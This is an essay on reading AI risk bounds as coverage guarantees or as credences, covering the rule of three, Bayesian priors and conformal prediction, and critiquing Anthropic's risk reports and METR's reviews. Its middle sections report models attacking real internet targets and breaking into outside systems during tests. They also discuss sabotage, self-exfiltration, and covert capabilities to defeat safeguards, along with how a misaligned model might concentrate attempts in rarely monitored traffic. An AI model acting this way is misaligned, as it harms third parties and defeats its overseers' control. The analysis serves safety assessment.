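# Coverage guarantees and subjective credence in AI risk claims

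## What a risk bound says and the two ways to read it

Developers test AI systems for harmful behaviour before releasing them. In a common kind of evaluation, they give a language model a fixed set of prompts and count the answers that a grader scores as harmful. The count can serve as evidence in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated setting. The format comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A safety case has objectives that the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for the arguments, and a scope within which they hold.

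The objective can be a number. In the sample case that Buhl and colleagues sketch for a general-purpose model, risk becomes unacceptable at a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. To argue that a system meets such an objective, a developer needs a risk bound: a statement that the rate or probability of a defined harm is at most a given value. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists confidence bounds on harm rates among the statistical arguments that a safety case can use. (Its own worked example is looser. It compares an estimated risk score of 0.18 with a threshold of 0.25 and accepts the system, with no allowance for error in the estimate.)

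A developer might report that a model's harm rate is below 0.57% "with 95% confidence". That sentence can mean two quite different things, and a single small test can illustrate both.

### A clean test of 520 prompts

Suppose a model answers 520 test prompts and gives no harmful output. This evidence alone doesn't justify believing that its harm rate is zero, even though the natural estimate is 0/520. It is more useful to ask how high the rate could be without making it surprising to see no harmful outputs.

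Call the harm rate p, and assume that the prompts are independent draws from one source. Each prompt then has a chance of 1 − p of passing without harm, and all 520 pass with probability (1 − p)^520. If p were 1%, a clean test would happen only 0.5% of the time. If p were 0.1%, it would happen 59% of the time, so a clean test hardly counts against that rate. The usual convention draws the line at 5%:

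(1 − p)^520 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) = 0.0057

If a model produces no harmful outputs on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 adversarial prompts, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful outputs is 0.57%, or about one in 174 prompts. Kaur (2026) gives the same figure in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the equation reduces to p ≈ 3/n for a test of n cases with no failures. For 520 prompts that gives 0.58%. Doctors know this as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon with 50 operations and no disasters can put the upper limit on the disaster rate no lower than 6%. Rare harms require large tests because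 a bound ten times lower takes ten times as many prompts with no failures.

The Clopper–Pearson method extends the calculation to tests with failures. The bound is the failure rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a 5% chance. One harmful output in 520 raises the bound to 0.91%.

### What the 95% describes

The true harm rate stays the same from one test to the next, but the bound varies with the prompts the tester draws. Coverage is the share of repeated uses of a procedure in which its bound is at or above the true rate. The confidence level is the coverage that the procedure guarantees, whatever the true rate is. So the 95% describes the whole procedure of drawing 520 prompts, counting failures and computing a bound.

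Under the theory of confidence intervals that Jerzy Neyman set out in 1937, a statistician who always uses 99% intervals will be right in about 99% of cases in the long run, even if every case concerns a different problem. But if one sample gives an interval from 1 to 2, Neyman denied that the true value has a 99% probability of lying in it. His answer was "obviously in the negative", because the value is a constant that either lies there or doesn't. He compared the statistician to the owner of a roulette bank, who knows how often the bank wins but can't work out from where the ball stopped how the gamblers had bet.

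The difference between the two readings has practical consequences. Imagine 1,000 developers, each testing a model whose true harm rate is 1%. About 5 get a clean test and announce an upper bound of 0.57%. About 28 see one harmful output and announce 0.91%. Both bounds are too low. The other 966 or so developers announce bounds above 1%, so about 97% of all the bounds are correct, which is more than the guaranteed 95%. Yet every bound announced after a clean test is false. If the true rate had been 0.1% for all the models, those bounds would have been correct.

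How far to trust the bound after a clean test therefore depends on what sort of models go into testing, which the confidence level does not account for. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, objected to classical confidence levels for software on these grounds. They wrote that such levels "ignore the base probability of programs being faulty in the first place" and so cannot support a decision to accept a program.

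### The same test as a credence

Bayesian statisticians supply the missing information explicitly, as a prior. They treat probability as credence, a person's or group's degree of belief in a claim. The prior is the set of credences held before the test. Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior, the credences held after the test, by giving more weight to the harm rates that make the observed result more likely.

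A uniform prior treats every harm rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. A clean test of 520 prompts multiplies the weight on each rate p by (1 − p)^520. After rescaling, the credence that the true rate is higher than p is (1 − p)^521. Setting this to 0.05 gives p = 0.57% again. The equation is the earlier one with 521 in place of 520, so the uniform prior has the same effect on the bound as one extra clean prompt.

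*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) gives an example of this coincidence from the protection software of a nuclear reactor. The plant's owner wanted to show that the software would fail on fewer than one in 1,000 demands to shut the reactor down. The software had to handle 4,603 simulated demands without failure for a 99% confidence bound, and 4,602 for a 99% credence under a uniform prior. Despite the similar figures, the 99% credence is about the software's failure rate, whereas the 99% confidence is about the bounds that such tests produce.

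A posterior also gives a probability for the next case, which a confidence bound does not. Averaging the harm rate over the posterior gives a 1 in 522 (0.19%) chance that the next prompt produces a harmful output. The chance that the next 520 prompts all pass is only about 50%. Littlewood and Wright thought a regulator really wanted predictions of this kind. They called it "dangerously misleading" to treat 99% confidence in a rate below one in 1,000 as if the rate were one in 1,000, because the remaining 1% allows for a rate of any size.

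Using an upper bound in place of a prediction can even make a risk look smaller. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a newborn girl who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the test's false-positive rate. Using that supposedly cautious figure put her chance of having the disorder below 2%, whereas using the posterior average, from a prior based on medical advice, put it at about 5%.

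### A different prior, a different answer

Agreement between the two methods depends on the uniform prior, which few people would hold if they thought about it, because it puts half its weight on harm rates above 50%. Winkler and colleagues tried alternatives on a hypothetical case in which a new X-ray contrast agent caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. When they instead built a prior around the older agent's known risk of 0.15%, the 95% bound fell to 0.11%.

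Before the 520-prompt test, someone might put half of their prior probability on a harm rate of exactly zero and spread the other half evenly from 0 to 100%. A clean test is certain if the rate is zero, and its chance averages 1 in 521 across the rates in the other half. A clean test therefore raises their credence that the rate is exactly zero from 50% to 521/522, or 99.8%.

The table compares the results of four priors on the same 520 clean results. The Jeffreys prior, in the second row, is another textbook choice for someone who claims to know nothing. It puts extra weight on rates near 0 and 100%.

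| Prior over the harm rate | 95% credence that the rate is at most | Chance that the next prompt is harmful | Chance that the next 520 are all clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 100% | 0.57% | 1 in 522 | 50% |
| Jeffreys | 0.37% | 1 in 1,042 | 71% |
| Half on zero, half uniform from 0 to 100% | 0 | 1 in 272,484 | 99.9% |
| Half on zero, half uniform from 0 to 1% | 0.22% | about 1 in 3,350 | 92% |

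Only the prior differs between the rows. In the last two, the person who thought a faulty model might fail on nearly every prompt ends up far more confident than the person who thought it would fail on 1% at most. This happens because a clean test nearly rules out frequent failures, so most of the first person's remaining probability is on a failure rate of zero. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, warn that a prior that looks pessimistic can lead to an optimistic conclusion. To avoid this, they fix only the prior probability of a zero failure rate and search for the least favourable way to distribute the rest. If that prior probability is one half, the chance that the next 520 prompts all pass is then at least 83%.

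Bertolino and Strigini defended placing a lump of belief at zero for very simple programs checked with great effort, or for cases where a formal proof excluded one particular kind of failure. A large language model that picks its words partly at random is a poor candidate for such a belief, and the 99.8% should not reassure anyone who would not have granted the 50% first.

### Three quantities that reports run together

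The harm rate is a fact about the model under a particular test. Kaur points out that it depends on where the prompts come from, how answers are scored, and what counts as one trial. For example, Anthropic's report on Claude 2 gave four harmful cases among 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not publish how many were harmful. Readers could therefore calculate a rate per prompt but not per response, although users receive individual responses.

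The confidence level describes the procedure, and the tester picks it before seeing any data. A person's credence that the claim is true depends on their prior. In the running example, the harm rate is unknown and the confidence level is 95%. The credence that the rate is at most 0.57% is 95% under the uniform prior and 99.99% under the prior in the table's third row. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) separate two of these quantities, distinguishing an expert's claim about a system's probability of failure from the expert's confidence in that claim.

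AI papers often blur the two readings. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical certificate for AI regulation, describes α, one minus the confidence level, as the probability that the true failure rate exceeds the certified threshold. For a certificate already issued, that probability is a credence, which the method cannot supply because it has no prior. The method does support a claim made before the test is run, that a model whose failure rate is above the threshold has at most an α chance of being certified. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) more carefully describes Clopper–Pearson bounds on a model's chance of harmful output as correct only up to a confidence level that the user chooses.

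A paper can also state the scope of its bound carefully without explaining what "95%" means. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) tests a system that turns plain English into engineering models, and finds no failures in 604 cases. The paper puts the failure rate below about 0.5% "with 95% confidence", and limits the claim to cases drawn from the mixture it tested. Most readers will take the 95% as a degree of belief, which is about right if they hold a uniform prior over the failure rate.

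Still, a bound with an ambiguous 95% is better than no bound. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reviewed fairness tests of AI hiring tools and found that 75% of the time the results had no estimate of variability.

### What the test cases must have in common with the next one

Both readings need some link between the test prompts and future prompts. The calculation of the 0.57% bound assumed that the prompts were independent draws from one distribution. A weaker assumption, exchangeability, is enough for many purposes. Cases are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint probability.

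Draws can be exchangeable without being independent. Suppose an urn holds two red balls and three white ones, and you draw from it without putting any back. The chance of red then white is 2/5 × 3/4, or 3/10, and the chance of white then red is 3/5 × 2/4, also 3/10. The draws are exchangeable because their order doesn't change the probability. They are not independent, because a red ball on the first draw leaves fewer red balls for the second. If you returned each ball before the next draw, the draws would be independent and still exchangeable, as independent draws from one distribution always are.

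If the test prompts and the next user's prompt are drawn at random from the same pool, then before anyone looks at the results, the user's prompt is no more likely to produce a harmful answer than any of the test prompts. Conformal prediction, the best-known source of coverage guarantees for AI models, needs no stronger assumption than this. Bayesians also rely on exchangeability. Under a uniform prior on the rate of harmful answers, the answers are not independent, because each harmless one lowers the chance that the next is harmful, from 1/2 at the start to 1/3 after one prompt and 1/522 after 520. They are still exchangeable, because the posterior depends on how many answers were harmful and not on their order.

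The prompts in a real set may not be independent, because their writers often produce many variants of a few templates, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. In Kaur's worked example of the standard correction, with ten prompts to a family and a correlation of 0.1 within families, the 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. By the rule of three, that would roughly double the bound, to 1.1%.

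### Coverage or credence

The law does not settle which reading of a risk bound to use. The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) show in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that "probability" there can be read as either frequentist (a long-run frequency) or Bayesian. They worry that a company could choose the frequentist reading, collect little data, observe no harm and report a probability of zero. A company could do this with the raw estimate of 0/n, but not with the upper bound, which is still 26% after ten prompts with no harm.

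People disagree about what a developer should supply before others rely on a claim that an AI system's risk is below some level. Those who favour coverage want a method with a known error rate, whose guarantee holds whatever anyone believed beforehand. Those who favour credence say the decision is about one particular system, so whoever makes it needs a probability for that system based on all the evidence, even though part of that probability is judgement.

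## What published safety cases and risk reports actually claim

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, regularly publishes reports on whether its systems could cause a catastrophe. It states its conclusions in words such as "very low" and "low", and outside reviewers use similar words. The documents also contain many measured rates, such as test scores and the share of traffic that a monitor samples, but no formula converts those rates into the final rating. The rating is a credence, so trusting it as a tested bound would be a mistake.

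### Anthropic's ratings

The series began with a practice run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025. The concern was misalignment, which roughly means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The report put the risk of misaligned actions that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible".

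Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) was the first under a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic rated the risk from two threats "very low but not negligible": sabotage by a model inside an organisation that relies on it, and help for people making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It rated the risk that models automate research and abruptly speed it up "very low", and rated novel chemical and biological weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

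The summary table gives no numbers for these ratings. The footnotes on sabotage use percentages to describe how much harm Anthropic has in mind. For instance, a very large effect is one that raises the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least 50% in relative terms, such as from 1% to 1.5%. But the footnotes give neither the starting likelihood nor the chance that such sabotage happens, so readers can't convert the 50% into a bound on risk.

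Anthropic said it would consider sabotage very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people stayed heavily involved in reviewing the models' work, and "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. Claude Opus 4.6, the main model in the report, fell somewhere between these extremes because it could do many tasks that take a specialist hours, though not with full reliability. Anthropic had to judge how close the model was to each extreme.

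In an update that April, Anthropic kept its rating of the risk at "very low" but said the risk was "higher than for previous models". A reader can't tell from this whether the risk rose by a tenth or tenfold.

### A sum whose terms are words

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is much more explicit about how its argument fits together. It covers the period up to 15 July and concentrates on two models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through its claims one by one. Anthropic defines the risk from misalignment as the expected catastrophic harm that nobody prevents, and divides misalignment into three kinds. One is already known. The second is unknown and pervasive, so that it would show across a broad range of situations. The third is unknown and appears only in particular contexts. Each kind contributes

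chance that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

As Mowshowitz points out, this is an accounting identity. It holds whatever the risk is, so the estimate depends entirely on the values put into it. Anthropic gives those values in words. It calls unknown pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", partly because earlier Claude models had shown none, and thinks safeguards are "somewhat likely" to stop the resulting harm. For the other two kinds, it rates the expected harm "low" and thinks safeguards are "likely" to stop it.

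Probabilities stated in words are hard to multiply. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 0.1% and "somewhat likely" to be stopped to mean that 30% of the harm remains, while another reads them as 5% and 50%. The product is 0.03% for the first reader and 2.5% for the second. Both readings are fairly ordinary, but the results differ by a factor of more than 80.

Multiplying probabilities also gives the wrong answer if they depend on each other. Much of the August argument rests on the single claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks Anthropic relies on. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. For example, if three safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. But if there is a 5% chance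 that the model has strong covert capabilities that would defeat all three, the chance is at least 5%. Mowshowitz raises the same problem with the "somewhat likely" rating, arguing that pervasive misalignment that is still unknown has by definition escaped detection, and that people rarely stop what they haven't detected.

The sum needs two more terms, one for harm by routes that Anthropic hasn't thought of and one for misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose. For the first, Anthropic lists eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself out of the company or planting flaws in code for later models to use, and claims that its threat modelling is sufficient. Mowshowitz objects that the eight would be good evidence about unlisted routes only if Anthropic had held them out as a test instead of designing its safeguards around them. This is the exchangeability condition again.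 A company can block routes it has prepared for more easily than routes it has never considered, so success against the listed routes is a poor guide to the unlisted ones.

Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". The total risk can't be lower than any one risk it includes, so it can't be "very low", as Mowshowitz also points out.

### Why the August rating went up

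Anthropic raised its overall risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In one, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had given Mythos 5 and other models internet access with their normal safeguards off, and in some runs the models attacked real targets. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's post about the report, notes that Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published the report.

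In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic finds the covered risk to be very low based on its claims, but out of caution rates it "only low due to increased uncertainty".

A rating that rises with uncertainty isn't necessarily subjective, because a confidence bound can do the same. If the tester with 520 clean prompts had to throw out all but 100 of them, the 95% bound would rise from 0.57% to 2.95%, although the model had not changed. That bound is calculated with a formula that uses the number of trials and keeps the coverage at 95%. Anthropic had no trials of catastrophe to count, and no procedure whose repeated use would make the word "low" correct in some stated share of cases. Its rating rose because it had become less sure of its own arguments. Without a measured rate behind it, a rating that changes for that reason can only express a degree of belief.

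Read as a credence, the change makes good sense. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is one in 100,000 if Anthropic's arguments are sound and one in 100 if they are flawed. Someone who is 99% sure of the arguments should put the chance at

0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00011

or about one in 9,100. If their confidence falls to 90%, the answer becomes about one in 990. The risk has risen ninefold without any new argument that the models are dangerous. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the reassuring arguments are wrong, so an incident that surprises the company can properly raise the rating before anyone has worked out what happened.

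If risk means expected harm, a result of "very low" should already account for doubt about the arguments. Anthropic instead reached "very low" first and allowed for that doubt afterwards. The published risk level may therefore be the company's credence plus a safety margin, and readers can't separate the two.

A credence can also rest on a mistaken belief about the facts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons did not run on traffic from the roughly 50,000 contractors who supply human feedback. The February estimate of "very low but not negligible" dates from that period. According to the security blog, Anthropic rated this risk less favourably too after the discovery.

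### What the outside reviews add

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these documents, including Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 (METR, 2026). METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new show of capability.

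Treated as a sample, those weeks prove almost nothing. If catastrophes occur at random at a constant rate, then by the rule of three, a month without one gives a 95% upper bound of three per month.

The clean record does more as evidence for a credence. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 5% credence that the model is badly misaligned in a way that would have a 60% chance of causing a visible incident within those weeks. After a clean record, Bayes' rule lowers the 5% to

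(0.05 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95) ≈ 2.1%

The update is justified because a model that dangerous would probably have caused some smaller trouble by then. But the weeks without trouble are no evidence against a model that behaves well until it has a good opportunity, because such a model would also have behaved well during that time. METR's wording fits this use of the evidence, since the record made it more confident in a conclusion it had mostly reached by other means.

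METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, was more critical of the February report's chapter on automated research. It did not find that the chapter adequately supported its "very low" rating. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous ability had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to show further progress. The rating rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. If their answers are treated as a sample, the calculation for a clean test would allow for up to 17% of similar staff disagreeing, even if all 16 agreed. A bigger survey would narrow that range, but the range would still only describe what Anthropic's staff believe.

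The reviews of the August report show that METR and Anthropic drew different conclusions from much the same evidence. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that much of the non-public evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can see METR's conclusions but only part of the basis for them.

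METR's access has varied a lot. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. A reviewer's credence adds less when the reviewer has seen only the developer's argument and not the data.

METR also states the conclusions of its own capability tests as credences. In June METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities, but the tasks were too easy to provide one. METR relied instead on background trends and some information from Anthropic, and concluded that the model was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. For the later Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) said it was uncertain but thought full automation of AI research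 and development was unlikely.

### Where the measured rates are

Sampled rates are easy to find in the lower-level evidence. The UK AI Security Institute ran one of its challenges 122 times across several models in July 2026, and in 10 runs (8.2%) a model took action against real targets on the live internet. If the runs were independent, the Clopper–Pearson method gives a 95% upper bound of about 13.5%, with a coverage guarantee.

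The pooled rate covers only one challenge, with safeguards removed and a particular mix of models. Of the 19 actions against real targets, 17 came from Mythos 5, so the pooled rate may well be too low for that model. Estimating the chance of catastrophe from this rate would require knowing how often the model meets similar conditions in use, how often its attacks would succeed, and how often a success would lead to disaster. Anthropic had no measured values for these quantities, and it moved its rating by one level on a verbal scale.

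Even searching a very large number of transcripts can leave the rate of incidents uncertain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers a separate set of cases, in which Claude broke into outside systems during security tests that were supposed to have no internet access. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have got online, and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious.

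Three in 141,000 is one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The incidents are nearly the same in both figures, but the rates differ by a factor of about 2,500 because the second divides by a much larger and mostly unrelated group of transcripts. Which group to divide by depends on how the model will be used next, which can't be determined from the counts. The search was also automated, so "no others" means none that it could detect.

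Anthropic argues that a model trying to cause harm from inside the company would probably need many attempts, that monitoring of internal traffic would catch some of them, and that people would then stop it. According to the security blog, one monitor reads 25% of the consequential tool calls (steps in which the model acts on a computer) from common coding systems, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools. If the monitor picks calls independently, a model would have to act 11 times in the first group for a 95% chance that the monitor reads at least one of the actions, and about 1,500 times in the second. This is a valid calculation of long-run frequency, but it covers only whether the monitor reads an action. It doesn't show whether the monitor would detect the harm, or whether a misaligned model would spread its attempts evenly or keep to the traffic that is rarely monitored.

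Benchmark scores support the conclusion even less directly. Mowshowitz reports scores of 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2 on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Either score could have a confidence interval, but Anthropic wrote, as quoted by Axios, that it was less confident about Model 2 than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Such a test can give a precise score but little information about how capable the next model is.

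The table sorts the main claims by these features.

| Claim | Form | Basis | Reading that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, October 2025: "very low, but not fully negligible" | Words | Judgement | Credence |
| Anthropic, February 2026: four ratings from "very low" to "low" | Words | Judgement, informed by tests and a staff survey | Credence |
| Anthropic, April 2026: "very low, but higher than for previous models" | Words, with a ranking | Judgement | Credence |
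| Anthropic, August 2026: misalignment risk "low" | Words, from a sum of products | Judgement, moved by incidents | Credence, perhaps with a margin |
| METR, March 2026: agrees with "very low but not negligible" | Words | Judgement and weeks of clean deployment | Credence |
| METR, June 2026: Mythos 5 "likely unable" to automate long research projects | Words | 38 tasks that set no upper bound, plus judgement | Credence |
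| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026: 10 of 122 runs | Number | Sampled runs | Coverage, for that challenge and mix of models |
| Anthropic, September 2026: four incidents in 481 million transcripts | Number | Search of past records | A count, and a rate only once someone chooses the group to divide by |

### What templates and regulators ask for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act, accepts risk estimates in numbers, words or a mixture. Its safety chapter calls for an estimate of the probability and severity of each systemic risk, and a risk-matrix cell that pairs an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact is enough. The code also calls for developers to include a safety margin for the uncertainties in their assessment when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. Anthropic's step from "very low" to "low"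 resembles such a margin. Reporting the estimate and the margin separately would be more useful to readers.

Safety case templates often argue for a yes-or-no conclusion. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model lacks the capabilities to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. The developer works out how a model might help attackers, picks test tasks to represent each route, and measures how the model does on them. The test scores are sampled rates, but the conclusion drawn from them doesn't include a rate. It uses the word "unacceptable" in place of a threshold, and readers have to supply their own credence that it is true. The earlier sample case by Buhl and colleagues uses a figure of one in ten million per year, which at least specifies what would count as failure, although no test of a model could sample events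 that rare.

*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) shows more explicitly how it gets from test results to a conclusion. Its example claim is that a model working as an agent inside an AI company won't leak sensitive information. A red team, which plays the attacker, builds models that try to leak data in a copy of the working environment, and the developer measures how often they succeed against the safeguards. Applying the result to the real model requires three premises. The red team must have brought out the model's full ability to leak data, the safeguards must work at least as well in deployment as in the test, and the developer must extrapolate cautiously from the measured results to a probability of a leak. The leak rate in the test can have a confidence bound, but the sampling behind that bound doesn't support the first two premises, so a developer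 who wants to attach a probability to the final claim has to judge how likely they are to hold.

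## The case for coverage: conformal prediction

People who favour coverage want each bound in a safety case to come from a procedure that rarely gives wrong bounds, whatever the true harm rate is. They don't want the case to end in a judged probability. The 0.57% bound from 520 clean prompts comes from such a procedure, and nobody has to say beforehand how safe the model probably is.

### Why rely on error rates

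Doing without a prior removes a source of dispute, because two people who apply the Clopper–Pearson formula to the same count get the same bound. In the earlier table, the same 520 clean answers gave 95% limits from 0 to 0.57%, depending on which of four priors was used. A developer that wants to release its model has a motive to prefer the lower limits, and if a regulator rejects the developer's prior, the test results can't settle the dispute.

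An outsider can also check an error rate against what happens. Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, give the example of a forecasting system that puts the chance of rain between 70% and 80% on 50 days of the year. The forecasts look sound if it rains on 38 of those days, but not if it rains on 20. A forecaster's probabilities may be credences, so credences can sometimes be checked this way too. The check requires a long run of outcomes, which nobody has for a catastrophe whose probability is rated "very low".

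Neyman's argument was about the long run, but a regulator must decide on a single model. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), argues that error rates matter for a single case too, because they measure how thoroughly a claim has been tested. In her account, a claim passes a severe test if it agrees with the data and the test would very probably have given a worse result had the claim been false. By this standard, a clean test of 520 prompts is good evidence for a harm rate below 1% but poor evidence for one below 0.1%, since a model with a rate of 0.1% would pass more often than not. The saturated tests that METR complained about fall short in the same way, because models would have scored near the maximum whether or not they had become much more capable.

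Coverage, like severity, does not give the probability that a claim is true. Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, defend the coverage view under the heading "Confidence says less than probability". They treat a 95% probability as an offer to take either side of a bet at 19 to 1. A statistician can safely offer those odds on a 95% method being correct before anyone has seen the data, but may want to withdraw the offer afterwards, because the data may show that this is one of the cases where the method is wrong. Shafer and Vovk still think it useful to know that 95% of a method's predictions are right, even when nobody can assign a 95% probability to each one.

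### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Clopper–Pearson bounds apply to counts of failures. Conformal prediction gives a similar guarantee for the individual predictions of any model. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their research group developed it in the 1990s. The method produces a set of answers rather than a single one, and this prediction set contains the true answer at a chosen rate.

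Full conformal prediction, the original version, retrains the model for every possible answer to every new case, which is infeasible for a large neural network. Split conformal prediction trains the model only once. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes it as the most widely used version.

Suppose a company has a classifier that sorts messages to a chatbot into five categories: harmless, cyberattack, fraud, weapons and self-harm. For each message, the classifier gives each category a probability, which may be badly wrong. The company wants prediction sets that contain the true category 90% of the time, so it sets the permitted miss rate, α, to 0.10.

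1. The company chooses a score function, which measures how badly a candidate answer fits a case according to the model. A common choice is one minus the probability that the classifier gives to the candidate. If the classifier gives fraud 5%, fraud scores 0.95.
2. It collects a calibration set of n labelled cases that played no part in training, and computes the score of each case's true answer. Here n is 99, so there are 99 scores.
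3. It sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up. With n = 99 and α = 0.10, the rank is 100 × 0.90 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Say this is 0.70.
4. For each new message, it puts every category that scores 0.70 or less into the prediction set. These are the categories with a probability of at least 30%.

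If the classifier gives a message 55% for harmless, 35% for cyberattack and 10% for the other three together, the prediction set is {harmless, cyberattack}.

### Why the set contains the truth 90% of the time

The guarantee has a short proof, though it may seem implausible because none of these steps checks whether the classifier is any good.

The true category of the new message has a score, although the company can't compute it without knowing the category. Together with the 99 calibration scores, that makes 100. The company fixed the score function before it looked at any of these cases and applies it to all of them in the same way, so if the cases are exchangeable, the scores are too. In that case, if no two scores are equal, every ordering of the 100 scores is equally likely, so the new score has a 1 in 100 chance of holding each rank from smallest to largest.

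The prediction set contains the true category if the new score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score. This happens exactly when the new score is among the 90 smallest of all 100, which has a probability of 90/100. For any n and α, as long as the rank is no greater than n,

P(the set contains the true answer) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

Rounding up adds less than 1/(n + 1), so without ties the coverage is never far above the target. Ties can only raise it.

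The "+ 1" counts the new case, and it matters when the calibration set is small. With ten calibration cases and a 90% target, the formula rounds 9.9 up to 10, so the threshold is the largest score and coverage is 10/11, or 91%. Without the "+ 1", the threshold would be the ninth smallest score, and coverage would be only 9/11, or 82%. With eight cases, the threshold would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so the prediction set has to include every category. A useful set therefore takes at least 9 calibration cases at 90% coverage and at least 9,999 at 99.99%.

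The calibration cases must be new to the model. A model usually fits its training cases better than new ones, so scores from training cases would be too low and the threshold too strict. An exercise in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) covers a subtler mistake. If a company chooses between two trained models by picking the one with the smaller error on the calibration set, and then uses the same set to compute the threshold, it loses the coverage guarantee.

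A poor classifier leads to larger sets with the same coverage, so coverage alone shows very little. For example, a procedure that ignores the message has 90% coverage if it returns all five categories nine times in ten and an empty set otherwise. Anyone who reports coverage should also report the size of the sets.

The guarantee holds for any score function, so a company can still use its prior beliefs, for example by building the score function from Bayesian posterior probabilities. Shafer and Vovk follow advice they credit to the statistician John Tukey, to secure validity under weak assumptions and then seek efficiency under stronger ones. Good beliefs will make the sets small and bad beliefs will make them large, but coverage is at least 90% either way. This seems to me the strongest argument for conformal prediction, because a regulator can accept the coverage guarantee without accepting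 the company's beliefs.

### What the 90% averages over

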